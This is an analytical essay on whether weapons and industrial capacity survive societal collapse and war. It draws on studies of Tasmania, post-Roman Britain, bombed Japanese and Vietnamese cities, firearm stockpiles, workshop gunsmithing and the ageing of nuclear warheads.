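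Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only tool the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the model's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. People can also make up for a lack of good teachers by practising more.

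They then found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of going hungry. Only two supported Henrich. One of them, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools.

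Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the model doesn't require everyone to copy the best person all the time. If learners copy the best person only a share *p* of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. The skill then changes more slowly, but N* stays the same unless *p* is zero. They also object that most of the unfavourable studies used census figures, although the relevant number is how many people exchange knowledge, including with other groups.

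Experiments haven't settled whether larger groups are better at keeping a complicated skill. Some have found that they are. But when groups of different sizes made paper planes over several generations of players in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), the smaller groups' planes improved most. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less in models of cumulative culture when complexity is defined differently.

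Henrich may well be wrong about Tasmania, but he could still be right that a skill can die out when too few people practise it. In his model, if a war kills four-fifths of the people who know a trade, the term ln N falls by ln 5, or about 1.6. If they all survive but are split into 100 equal groups that can't communicate, ln N falls by ln 100, or about 4.6, for each group. That does as much damage as killing 99 per cent of them, so if the model is right, keeping roads, ships and radios working could matter more to a trade than the number of deaths. The model leaves out books, however. A good manual would reduce α, and survivors today would have many more manuals than the Tasmanians, who had no writing.

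### Ten thousand years of weapons

Single cases can mislead, and historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. For *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues instead chose 35 regions around the world, from Hawaii to the Paris Basin, and identified the 373 societies that had controlled them at the turn of every century from the Stone Age to the Industrial Revolution. They recorded which of 46 military technologies, including metals, armour, missiles, animals and fortifications, each society used on a significant scale, and combined the answers into a score for that society.

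They then tried to predict each region's score from conditions a century earlier. The best predictor was the region's previous score. Weapons also advanced faster when the world's population was larger, when a region lay closer to the Silk Roads across Asia, and after iron and mounted warfare had spread. Sharing a language family with well-armed societies helped too. Productive farming had a weaker effect, which didn't appear in every check. The full model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in scores. Without each region's own history and cultural links, it still accounted for 72 per cent.

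The size of a state and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Arabia had no large states in about 300 CE, but as trade connected it with Rome and Persia, it adopted much of the military technology used elsewhere in Eurasia. This fits what happened in the west after Rome fell, where a small Frankish kingdom could keep up with its enemies' weapons because it was in constant contact with them.

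Turchin and colleagues found that scores generally rose but that regions sometimes lost technologies "for a time". They don't count these losses or say how long they lasted, and their method would miss many of them. A weapon that disappeared in 410 and returned by 490 would not appear as a loss in data taken once a century. The researchers also recorded only whether a society used a technology, so a kingdom with a few thousand mail shirts could get the same score as an empire with a hundred thousand.

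One theory that they discuss, from Rein Taagepera and Michael Kremer, leaves out loss altogether. It says that technology T grows at a rate

dT/dt = kNT

where N is the world's population and k is a positive constant. If a war cut the population from 8 billion to 1.6 billion, technology would grow at a fifth of the speed, but it would never go backwards. In Henrich's model, by contrast, skills decline once N falls below the threshold. The equation from Taagepera and Kremer may describe long-term growth well, but it can't be right about Britain in the fifth century.

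If the patterns that Turchin and colleagues found still hold, a nuclear war would reduce the world's population and the contact between regions, both of which helped weapons advance. But they present their causal conclusions as provisional, and none of their data comes from a century in which most of the world's people died. The study is better evidence that small states can stay well armed than of what would follow a global disaster.

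### Crafts lasted, whatever they made

| Collapse | Weapons lost or made scarce | What those had depended on | Weapons people still made | Weapon level before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, about 1200 BCE | Chariot forces, bronze body armour | Palace stores and imported metal | Swords and spears, later of iron | 2 and 2 |
| Western Roman Empire, fifth century CE | Armour for ordinary soldiers, most large catapults | Taxes and state factories | Swords, spears, bows, and mail for the rich | 2 and 2 |
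| Tasmania, over the past 8,000 years | Perhaps barbed spears | Contact with the mainland, if Henrich is right | One-piece spears, clubs | 1 and 1 |

In the two collapses that involved metal weapons, large organisations stopped producing arms while individual smiths carried on. The number of good weapons fell much further than their quality. Even in Tasmania, people seem to have kept making everything that one person could produce from nearby materials, except bone points.

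Some of this may reflect what archaeologists happen to find. Pagan warlords in early medieval England were buried with their swords, while late Roman soldiers usually weren't, because their swords belonged to the state and burial customs were different. Graves therefore make post-Roman swords look more common, relative to Roman ones, than they were. The Frankish price list and Theodoric's letter don't have this problem, and both suggest that fine weapons were still available but expensive.

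Greek fire is a partial exception, because the eastern Romans lost it while their state survived. They used this burning liquid against enemy ships from the 670s, and only a few people knew how to make and launch it. They stopped using it at some point in the later Middle Ages, and chemists still argue about the recipe. Any weapon that depends on a handful of experts could be lost in the same way, and there are more such weapons today than there were then.

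Swords survived because making them was a craft, so their survival doesn't show that weapons in general survive a collapse. A smith needed charcoal, scrap iron and an apprentice, and could find all of them within a day's walk. Rifles and artillery shells come from factories, which have much more in common with the Roman arms works, or even the potteries, than with a smithy. If large-scale production fails and crafts persist, as they did in Greece and Rome, a modern collapse should take away levels 4 and 5 and leave survivors with whatever a good workshop can make. That would be a much greater fall than the Greeks or Romans went through, but survivors wouldn't necessarily be reduced to swords, because today's workshops have far better tools than a medieval smith had.

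### Neighbours, farmers and the role of war

The Greeks and the British also recovered partly by borrowing. The Greeks got their alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had kept writing through the same crisis. The British relearned mortared building from the Continent. Constantinople kept its arms factories and much of its engineering for centuries after the west had lost them. A worldwide collapse would leave nobody to borrow from, so recovery could take longer than the 300 or 400 years it took for the pottery wheel to return to Britain or writing to Greece.

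Survivors of older collapses also depended less on one another, an advantage that Kemp thinks modern people lack. Perhaps eight or nine in ten Romans worked on the land, and after the cities emptied they could usually feed themselves and some smiths. Britain is still a warning, because its people lost the potter's wheel after only three and a half centuries of buying pots from specialists, and people today buy almost everything from specialists.

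Survivors of a modern collapse would have the advantage of widespread literacy. Linear B disappeared because only a few clerks used it, and for one purpose, but billions of people can now read, so survivors could use the written instructions that MacAskill counts on.

War played a limited part in these collapses. It played none in Tasmania, where the sea rose. In Greece, attackers probably burned at least some of the palaces, but drought and earthquakes may have made the attacks possible. War mattered most in the Roman west, where invasions and civil wars took away the provinces that paid the army. But plague had cut silver mining long before, and Britain lost more skills than Italy, although the fighting in Italy was much worse. British industry was ruined mainly by the end of Roman pay and trade.

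In all of these wars, soldiers damaged technology indirectly, by cutting off the taxes, customers and imports that specialists lived on. They could not have burned every smithy in Gaul. Nuclear weapons could destroy most of a country's factories in a day and kill the people who know how to run them. The bombing of industry in the twentieth century is a closer comparison for that kind of damage than the fall of Mycenae.

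## What modern wars did to the capacity to make things

German factories made about three times as many weapons in July 1944 as at the start of 1942, although Allied bombers attacked Germany throughout that period. Output collapsed only in the last months of the war, when bombing paralysed the railways that carried coal and Allied armies overran the mines and factories.

Economists have since found that most bombed places recovered within about a generation. But these places had help that a larger war might take away, and the bombs had usually destroyed far more buildings than people.

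### Japan's bombed cities

American bombers destroyed about 2.2 million buildings in 66 Japanese cities, almost half of the buildings there, and killed about 300,000 people. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein examined whether such cities regained their former place in the country, using the populations of 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombers had hardly touched about four-fifths of these, which gave the economists many cities to compare with the rest.

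Their model treats a city's share of Japan's population as the sum of a permanent part, which reflects advantages such as a good harbour, and temporary disturbances. A fraction ρ of each disturbance lasts into the next period. Growth after the war, measured in logarithms of the share, is then

growth from 1947 to 1960 = (ρ − 1) × (change caused by the bombing) + other influences

If the damage were permanent, ρ would be 1 and the bombed cities would grow no faster than the rest. If it disappeared completely, ρ would be 0 and the multiplier would be −1. Davis and Weinstein estimated the multiplier at −1.05, so the typical city had regained its relative size by 1960. After allowing for each city's prewar growth rate, they found that recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965.

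Because a city might have shrunk during the war for reasons unrelated to bombs, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the wartime change in its size that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. Much of the variation in bombing had little to do with a city's economic prospects. Sapporo was too far north for most of the bombers, and Nagasaki suffered an atomic attack because cloud hid the first target, Kokura. Government money for rebuilding explains little of the recovery. It accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by 55 to 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960.

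Cities recovered their industry as well as their population. Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that cities typically regained even the industries they had specialised in.

These studies compare cities' shares, though, and those would have stayed the same if every Japanese city had lost nine-tenths of its people and factories. Japan's total output passed its pre-war level in the 1950s, but a comparison between its cities can't explain why. The bombing also killed relatively few of the people whose homes it destroyed. In the 144 cities that had any deaths, about 1 per cent of residents died on average, and most of those who left were refugees who could come back.

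### Hiroshima's outskirts

Hiroshima is a harder test because so many of its people died. About 340,000 people lived there in 1944, and some 140,000, or about two in every five residents, had died by the end of 1945, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *World War II to the Early Postwar Period*. The city still returned to its pre-war growth path, though slightly later than other cities did.

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's layout of homes and jobs had recovered within five years. In their model, people and businesses went back to the ruined centre because each benefited from being near the others. The model also allows an outcome in which the centre doesn't recover, so the rebuilding depended partly on people expecting one another to return.

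The bomb had also left much of the city's industry standing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which inspected Hiroshima after the surrender, judged that plants responsible for nearly three-quarters of its industrial output could have been working normally within 30 days if the war had continued. One of the surviving factories belonged to Toyo Kogyo, now Mazda, which had made army rifles during the war. It was about five kilometres from the explosion, behind a hill, and was making three-wheeled trucks again by December 1945.

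A modern warhead might not spare such a factory. The distance at which a given level of blast occurs grows with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a 500-kiloton warhead would do the same damage as Hiroshima's 15-kiloton bomb at

(500 ÷ 15)^(1/3) ≈ 3.2

times the distance. Without the hill, a factory five kilometres away would suffer roughly the blast that Hiroshima's buildings suffered at 1.6 kilometres, and the bomb destroyed nearly everything within that range. Hiroshima is therefore good evidence that people can rebuild a city after an atomic attack, but its industry had a much easier start than a city hit by a larger warhead would have.

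### Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia

Vietnam was much poorer than Japan, and American aircraft dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as the US Air Force had used in the Second World War. If bombing can trap a place in poverty, it should have done so there. Miguel and Roland (2011) tested this in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* by comparing 584 districts. A tenth of the districts had received about 70 per cent of the bombs, missiles and rockets.

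Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts would be unreliable, because American planners chose their targets and may have bombed poor, remote areas more heavily. Miguel and Roland avoided this problem by using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, which divided North and South Vietnam from 1954. The heaviest bombing fell near the line, but foreign governments had negotiated its position and might as easily have chosen the 16th or 18th parallel. Districts near it were therefore bombed more for reasons that had little to do with their economic future. The method would fail if closeness to the line affected poverty in some other way, such as by putting a district far from Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. But distance from those cities should have made the bombed districts look poorer than the others, and they did not look poorer.

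Miguel and Roland estimated that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a Vietnamese district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. That year, 41 per cent of Vietnam's population was poor. Heavily bombed districts had at least as much access to electricity as others, partly, it seems, because the government invested more there. Their later *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* corrected an error that had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, which changed the estimates only modestly.

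Miguel and Roland's method can't detect harm that the war did to every Vietnamese district alike. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. They think the war may explain some of that gap, but they call this speculative. Most of the bombed districts also had little industry to lose.

In the late 1960s, one American bombing campaign destroyed 59 per cent of North Vietnam's power plants and 65 per cent of its oil storage. The North fought on with rifles, tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, most of which came from the Soviet Union and China. Bombing North Vietnam's factories couldn't reduce its army to simple weapons while two great powers were willing to supply better ones.

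Results from neighbouring countries are less encouraging. Smith's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research that found lasting economic harm in northern Laos, and a study by Lin that found the same in Cambodia. In Cambodia, unexploded bombs caused the harm by making some of the most fertile land too dangerous to farm. Clearing a field of bombs may take decades, much longer than putting up a new building. The bombing of Laos also slowed the country's growth and its shift away from farming, according to JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021).

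### Losing buildings and losing scientists

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how much research German and Austrian science departments produced after losing scientists and after losing buildings. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities, and a few years later Allied bombs wrecked many of the buildings.

Some departments lost many of their scientists, while others lost none. The government chose its victims for their ancestry or politics, not because their departments were in decline, so the departments that kept everyone show roughly what would have happened to the others without the losses. The bombing allows a similar comparison, because the crews aimed at cities, not chemistry laboratories.

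Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments typically differ), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists did particular harm. The same percentage loss of buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary.

Ukraine's experience is similar so far. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that the loss of people was the main reason the country's research output had fallen since the war began.

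Buildings and machines can still matter. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that equipment is easy to replace when it is generic and readily available. A chemist in 1950 could order new glassware, but a chipmaker that lost its most advanced lithography machines could replace them only through ASML. Steelworks and machine shops probably fall somewhere in between.

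### Why defeated countries caught up

In the 1970s the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared countries' output after the two world wars with the trend of their pre-war growth. The losers, whether capitalist or socialist, had returned to their old path after 15 to 20 years. They called this the "phoenix factor".

The standard economic theory of growth, which Miguel and Roland also use, offers an explanation. It gives output as

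Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of workers, A stands for technology and institutions, and α is often put at about one-third. If a war destroys half the capital but no workers, output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or 79 per cent of its old level. Each new machine then adds nearly 60 per cent more output than it would have added before the war, because there are idle workers to use it. Investment therefore pays unusually well, and the country catches up.

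If the war instead kills half the workers and leaves the machines, output falls to 63 per cent, and an extra machine adds less output than before. More investment can't make up the loss quickly, because new workers have to grow up and learn their trades. The formula probably understates the problem, since it treats all workers as interchangeable, whereas the departments Waldinger studied suffered most when they lost particular people.

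Catching up also requires people to save, and families who must eat everything they grow can't set anything aside for new machines. A country of such families could stay poor indefinitely, which economists call a poverty trap. Miguel and Roland found no such trap in Vietnam, but Vietnam didn't have years of failed harvests caused by soot, as might follow a nuclear war.

*Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, by Kugler and others, later tested the phoenix factor against the most severe wars since 1920. All the countries made up their population losses. The most developed ones also recovered economically within a generation, but less developed countries regained only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed did worst.

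A broader and more pessimistic study, *The Economic Consequences of War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), examined 135 conflicts in 115 countries over the past 75 years. It found that output fell by 12 per cent on average and hadn't recovered ten years later. The falls were larger in civil wars, which damage the institutions a country would use to rebuild. But ten years is too short to rule out a recovery that takes 15 to 20. Even a permanent loss of 12 per cent would matter little to the question of primitive weapons, because a country that could make tanks before the loss could still make them afterwards.

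### Paraguay after 1870

Paraguay is an extreme case of a country losing people to war. From 1864 to 1870 it fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in a war that CEPR, a network of economists, describes as possibly the most damaging between states in modern times. *Country of Women?* (Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the war killed up to 70 per cent of Paraguay's men. Historians dispute the toll, and some think it was far lower.

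Before the War of the Triple Alliance, Paraguay had used foreign engineers, many of them British, to build a railway, an arsenal and an ironworks at Ybycuí. The ironworks cast cannon until enemy troops destroyed it in 1869, and it never reopened. Paraguay lost most of its ability to make heavy weapons and didn't make the kind of postwar recovery that Organski and Kugler called the "phoenix factor".

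Yet Paraguay fought its next major war with rifles, machine guns and mortars, and defeated Bolivia between 1932 and 1935. It had bought most of these weapons abroad or captured them. Its soldiers were better armed than their grandfathers had been, although Paraguay could make very few of the weapons itself. The saying's third claim was nearly true of Paraguay, but the fourth was false because foreign factories were still open.

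### War as a spur to technology

Some economists argue that war advances technology. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan examines six American industries: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet, and communication and Earth-observation satellites. He concludes that each would have developed substantially later without military research funding and purchases. In his book of the same title, Ruttan (2006) adds that military spending is unlikely to produce such revolutionary technologies again without a major war.

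A *Review article* in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal* criticises the book's research as too casual to support its conclusions, and notes that it covers only the United States after 1945. Six successes don't show what the same engineers would have invented with civilian money. Even if Ruttan is right, his examples come from a country whose factories no enemy had bombed, and much of the spending was preparation for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. The examples suggest that an arms race can speed up technology, but they don't show what a country can invent after losing its cities.

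### What the rebuilders could count on

West Germany and Japan rebuilt while the world's largest industrial economy, the United States, was undamaged. The United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and Japan roughly $2 billion. Trade probably mattered more in the long run, because Japan had to import nearly all its oil and most of its iron ore. By 1945, many of its factories were idle because American submarines and mines had cut off their materials.

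The war had also damaged the countryside much less than the cities. About half of Japan's workers farmed in the late 1940s, and hungry city people took trains to the villages to trade clothes for rice. Japan kept its ministries and local officials under the American occupation, and in Germany the occupying armies had local governments running again within months.

A conventional war over Taiwan could leave most of the conditions for industrial recovery in place. Aid and trade would shrink, but farms and governments would survive in nearly every country, so the record since 1945 is strong evidence that industry would recover.

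Japan's recovery after 1945 is much weaker evidence about recovery from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The United States, which paid for most of the postwar rebuilding, would be in ruins, and soot might also ruin harvests in the countryside. Countries outside the fighting might keep their governments and some trade with one another, so they would have the best chance of rebuilding as Japan did, though without a benefactor as large as the United States.

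Most residents of Japan's firebombed cities also lived to rebuild them, but fewer people would survive a nuclear war to do the same. If Waldinger's results carry over from laboratories to workshops, a government that wanted to preserve its industry should worry more about its toolmakers and chemical engineers than about the buildings they work in. It could train them in many towns instead of a few, and move some out of the cities in a crisis. Specialised machines such as lathes would need protection too, because toolmakers can't make much without them.

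Skilled people can also move. A country that lost its industry might lose its surviving engineers to one that still had factories. This would slow the first country's recovery but help the second keep making modern arms. The Nazis dismissed the physicist Hans Bethe from his post at the University of Tübingen in 1933. Ten years later he was running the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he helped design the atomic bomb.

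## What weapons survivors could keep, repair and make

A country that lost its arms factories in a great-power war would still have the guns it already owned. *Global Firearms Holdings*, from the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimates that the world had about one billion firearms at the end of 2017. Civilians held 857 million of them, armies 133 million and police forces 23 million. The army and police figures are less certain than the civilian one because the Survey had registration data on civilian guns from 133 countries and territories, but only 28 countries had released figures on their military stocks and 28 on their police stocks.

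The Survey had published no newer world total by August 2026. Its head of data, Nicolas Florquin, says in Swissinfo's *Global firearm count surpasses one billion* that the stock grows every year, with 13 million new guns a year for the American market alone. Swissinfo also reports that the total has doubled in 20 years, which is hard to believe because *Global Breakdown of Firearms Numbers* (Karp, 2018) notes that the Survey's estimate for 2006 was already 875 million.

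The worst nuclear winter that researchers have modelled in detail might leave food for about 1.7 billion people. If all the guns survived, there would be roughly six for every ten people, compared with one for every seven or eight in 2017. But they would be unevenly spread. Americans own 393 million of the civilian guns, more than one each, while Japan and Indonesia have fewer than one for every hundred people. Many of the American guns would be in ruined cities.

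Guns typically last several decades and often pass from one conflict to the next, according to *Small arms*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Many of the Afghans who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s started with Lee-Enfield rifles, a British design from the 1890s. But neglect can ruin a gun much sooner. Malik, in *Darra Adam Khel*, describes a Turkish shipment to the same fighters of 60,000 rifles and over 100 million rounds of ammunition, most of it corroded or faulty.

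### Why ammunition would run out first

In 1996 and 1997, mutinous soldiers in the Central African Republic seized modern rifles from Zairean troops and police who were crossing the border. The rifles worked, but they took 5.56 mm cartridges, the usual Western size, which were almost impossible to find there. The soldiers threw the rifles into the Ubangi River. The Small Arms Survey's *Rounding out the Gun* (2005) uses the story to explain why ammunition is often harder to get than weapons. A rifle can fire thousands of cartridges, each of which can be used only once.

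Cartridges keep for a long time in a cool, dry place. United Nations experts concluded in 1999 that they can last 50 years or more in sealed packaging at a steady temperature. Armed groups in the Pacific have used cartridges left over from the Second World War, although water had spoiled some of them. Damp can ruin ammunition much sooner. In 1985, Egypt sent the Afghans 30,000 mortar bombs that were useless because their cartridges had swollen.

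Heat also shortens their life. According to TNO's *Lifetime prediction of ammunition*, from a Dutch research institute, a rise of 10 °C generally makes chemical reactions two to three times faster. If the ageing of the powder is what ends a cartridge's life, then

life in the warmer store = life in the cooler store ÷ *k*^(Δ*T*/10)

where Δ*T* is the temperature difference in degrees and *k* is between 2 and 3. Cartridges that would last 50 years in a cool bunker might last 17 to 25 in a shed that is 10 °C warmer. A nuclear winter would slow the ageing, but probably not for long enough to matter much.

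Old ammunition often turns up in wars. Small Arms Survey's *Across Conflict Zones* (2014) covers 560 samples collected in seven countries and territories with recent fighting, including Libya and Syria. More than half dated from the Cold War, so they were at least twenty years old. Each sample was a type of cartridge and might represent a handful of rounds or a million, so the study can't show what share of the shooting was done with old stock.

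An army at war would probably fire its cartridges before they had time to spoil. In 2004 the US Army expected to need 1.5 billion a year, or about 1,500 for each of its roughly one million soldiers, including reservists. Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia, who were desperately short of ammunition after China stopped supplying them, carried only 60 each into an attack. If 10,000 survivors had 100 million cartridges, about 130 truckloads, they would run out in less than seven years at the American rate. If each survivor instead carried 60 into each of ten attacks a year and fired them all, the stock would last almost 17 years.

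Some survivors would inherit large stocks of ammunition. Ukraine estimated in the early 2000s that it held 2.5 million tonnes of all kinds. Replacing cartridges would be harder than storing them. Although 76 countries made small-calibre ammunition in 2003, most of the plants bought many of their parts from other companies, so a factory that escaped the bombing could still close if one supplier did.

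Shortages would also change which weapons people chose. During the conflicts in Bougainville and the Solomon Islands, people made guns by hand to fit old Second World War cartridges. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with limited ammunition mostly saved their bullets for young and middle-aged men and used machetes on other victims. So level 2 weapons could come back into use while level 4 guns were still plentiful.

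### The workshops of Darra Adam Khel

Survivors wouldn't need a modern factory to make more guns. In Darra Adam Khel, a small Pakistani town near the Afghan border, families of gunsmiths copy foreign weapons. Malik thinks they have made arms there for hundreds of years, though Dawn's *Darra Adamkhel's century-old illegal firearms industry is slowly dying* gives the trade a shorter history.

Until the late 1970s, the smiths worked with small amounts of iron from scrap and from foundries elsewhere in Pakistan, without reliable electricity. They made few guns, mostly shotguns and similar weapons, and the quality suffered. British officials had once licensed them to arm the border tribes, apparently to discourage the tribes from smuggling in much better foreign weapons.

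The war in Afghanistan brought modern rifles to copy and plenty of scrap from wrecked tanks and aircraft. With electricity and better machines, a workshop of four or five skilled people could make a Kalashnikov in a day. Malik cites a 2003 estimate that the town produced 20,000 weapons a year, and a later one from a Pakistani sporting-arms company that works out at 144,000 to 252,000. Even the lower estimate could arm those 10,000 imaginary survivors twice over every year.

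Darra is good evidence that workshops can make level 3 weapons and the simpler level 4 ones, but the town was never cut off from industry. Its scrap went to a foundry in Lahore, which sent back usable iron. Its workshops also specialise in different parts and sell them to one another, so together they resemble a factory more than a village smithy. Survivors of a great-power war would have more scrap than Darra ever did, but they might have nobody who knew the trade.

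Gunmaking skills are fairly widespread. The United Nations research institute UNIDIR (2024) found that criminals and armed groups in every region of the world were increasingly using illegal workshop-made guns, some crude and some very sophisticated. The sophisticated ones may be the least useful after a collapse. People who 3D-print gun parts, for example, often buy the other parts ready-made.

The older craft is declining where it was strongest. Darra still had about 8,000 gunsmiths when Dawn reported on the town, but high production costs were hurting them. The Express Tribune's *The forgotten gunsmiths of Sakhakot* describes another Pakistani town that once had more than 500 workshops, most of which have closed. A collapse would remove competition from factories, but that would not help much if the last gunsmiths had already retired.

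Ammunition is the weak point here too. The Small Arms Survey found that fewer people make military cartridges by hand than guns, and that handmade cartridges are usually less reliable. Survivors who could no longer get reliable cartridges might have to drop to level 3. Armies used muskets and black powder for centuries before modern chemical plants existed.

### Drones, trucks and aircraft

Small attack drones would run out quickly. Most blow up on impact, so armies use them up like shells, and Ukraine has been building millions a year. The batteries of drones left in storage would lose capacity even if nobody used them, and survivors would have no new chips for repairs. A few reconnaissance drones might keep flying for years if their owners saved them for important missions.

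Trucks and tanks need fuel first and spare parts soon afterwards. Petrol starts to go stale within months, and untreated diesel may not last much more than a year or two. A country with oil wells and a simple refinery could keep its vehicles running for longer. Drivers could also make gas from wood, as they did for hundreds of thousands of European vehicles during the Second World War, though the engines had less power and the equipment was bulky.

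Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for more than forty years, even though the Americans stopped supplying spare parts. It stripped grounded aircraft, smuggled parts and made its own. But Iran had refineries, factories and foreign dealers to buy from. Without any of these, survivors would probably lose their jets within a few years and keep some trucks running for a decade or two.

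### Nuclear warheads without upkeep

The National Academies scenarios assume that each side fires only about half its warheads, so hundreds or thousands could survive the war. Without maintenance, they would soon become unreliable. *Quenching the Nuclear Stockpile's Thirst for Tritium* (Beldio, 2026) explains that every active American warhead contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that has to come from a nuclear reactor. Beldio, an official at the agency that maintains the warheads, writes that the stockpile "will atrophy" without steady tritium production.

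Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the share left after *t* years is

(1/2)^(*t*/12.3)

About 57 per cent remains after ten years, 18 per cent after thirty and 6 per cent after fifty.

Survivors could fill some warheads with tritium taken from others. The United States reused tritium from dismantled warheads after its last tritium reactor stopped in 1988, and it didn't collect any new tritium until 2007. If tritium were lost only to radioactive decay, 1,000 full warheads would contain enough to fill about 570 after ten years, or 180 after thirty. But the work takes specialised plants and trained staff, and an enemy would have had good reason to bomb both.

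It is much less clear what an old warhead would do if somebody tried to use it. The Lyncean Group cites a 1999 statement by the US Department of Energy that no weapon in the American arsenal could function as designed without tritium. "As designed" leaves open whether a warhead without tritium could still produce a weaker nuclear explosion. The Hiroshima bomb contained no tritium, but it was designed to work without it. No public source gives the odds that a neglected modern warhead would fail completely.

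The plutonium core, or pit, should last far longer. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, found that the plutonium in most types of warhead had a credible minimum lifetime of more than 100 years, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that some effects of ageing have appeared since 2010, but none that casts doubt on how the weapons would perform today. Most American pits are at least 30 years old, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

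All this evidence comes from weapons that technicians inspect and service. Even so, an official list published by GAO contains 90 known exceptions and limitations in the American arsenal, 15 of which concern reliability. Seals, electronics, conventional explosives and missiles also age. Probably few warheads would still work as intended after thirty years of complete neglect, but an enemy might not want to risk being hit by one that did. A government with ten doubtful warheads could deter an invasion long after its own engineers had stopped trusting them.

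### Whether survivors would fight organised wars

The saying's fourth claim is that people would later fight wars with whatever they had left. An organised war needs leaders who can feed soldiers for weeks and enemies within reach, and scattered survivors might have neither.

People usually behave better after disasters than films suggest. Sociologists who studied floods, earthquakes and bombing raids in the twentieth century found a great deal of cooperation, and less looting and panic than officials had expected. But in nearly all those cases, help was coming from outside. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have to compete for food without that help, so these studies are only moderately reassuring.

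Studies disagree on whether natural disasters make civil war more or less likely. In 2008, Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts found that natural disasters made civil conflict more likely, especially in poorer and more unequal countries. In 2012, Rune Slettebak found that countries hit by storms, floods and other weather disasters had a lower risk of civil war. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 struck two places with long-running wars. Rebels and the government made peace in Aceh, Indonesia, the following year, while the war in Sri Lanka resumed and got worse.

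The results of state failure also vary. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and *Across Conflict Zones* describes more than two decades of war and relative statelessness there. Somaliland, in the north, declared independence the same year and has been relatively peaceful, even though the town of Burao has a thriving arms market. Plentiful weapons weren't enough to keep a war going there. But Somaliland replaced the failed state with its own government, so it isn't an example of peace without a state.

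UNODA reports that ammunition shortages have led some combatants to seek a peaceful settlement. But former rebels in Mali and Uganda told researchers that they usually responded to shortages by attacking a government arsenal.

The Russian Civil War is the most useful precedent for organised war during an industrial collapse. By 1920, Russia's large factories were producing perhaps a fifth or less of their 1913 output, and Petrograd had lost about two-thirds of its people. Yet the Red Army grew to about five million men. It fought with a lot of cavalry and with rifles, machine guns and armoured trains, many of them left over from the tsar's army. Russia still had some working arms plants, and the Red Army's enemies got supplies from abroad, so the war doesn't show whether armies could fight with leftover weapons alone.

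The survivors most likely to go to war would probably also be the best able to keep guns working. A ruler who can tax farmers and feed an army can also feed gunsmiths, guard an arsenal and send people to look for scrap. Groups too poor or scattered to do this could still raid their neighbours, but they would find it hard to fight a larger war. This weakens the saying about sticks and stones, because the people most likely to be left with such weapons would be the least able to fight an organised war.

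### Likely weapons after 1, 10, 50 and 200 years

The entries in the table below are inferences from the lifetimes and cases above. The middle column applies if every country loses its arms factories and nobody has restarted them by the date given.

| Years after the collapse | If no country has arms factories | If at least one country kept them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factory-made rifles and artillery, some vehicles and drones, perhaps nuclear weapons (level 4, some 5) | The same, with new supplies for some armies |
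| 10 | Rifles with rationed cartridges, workshop-made guns, few engines (levels 3 and 4) | Factory-made rifles, ammunition and trucks (level 4) |
| 50 | Mostly workshop-made guns, with some old rifles, blades and bows (levels 2 and 3) | Level 4 arms, which other countries buy or capture |
| 200 | Muskets where people can make gunpowder, otherwise swords and bows (levels 2 and 3) | Level 4 or higher |

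The first row is the most reliable, because hardly anything in an arsenal spoils in a year. By year ten, much depends on how often people have fought. A country that had been at peace since the collapse could start a new war with nearly all its pre-war cartridges, while one that had fought every summer might already be making its own.

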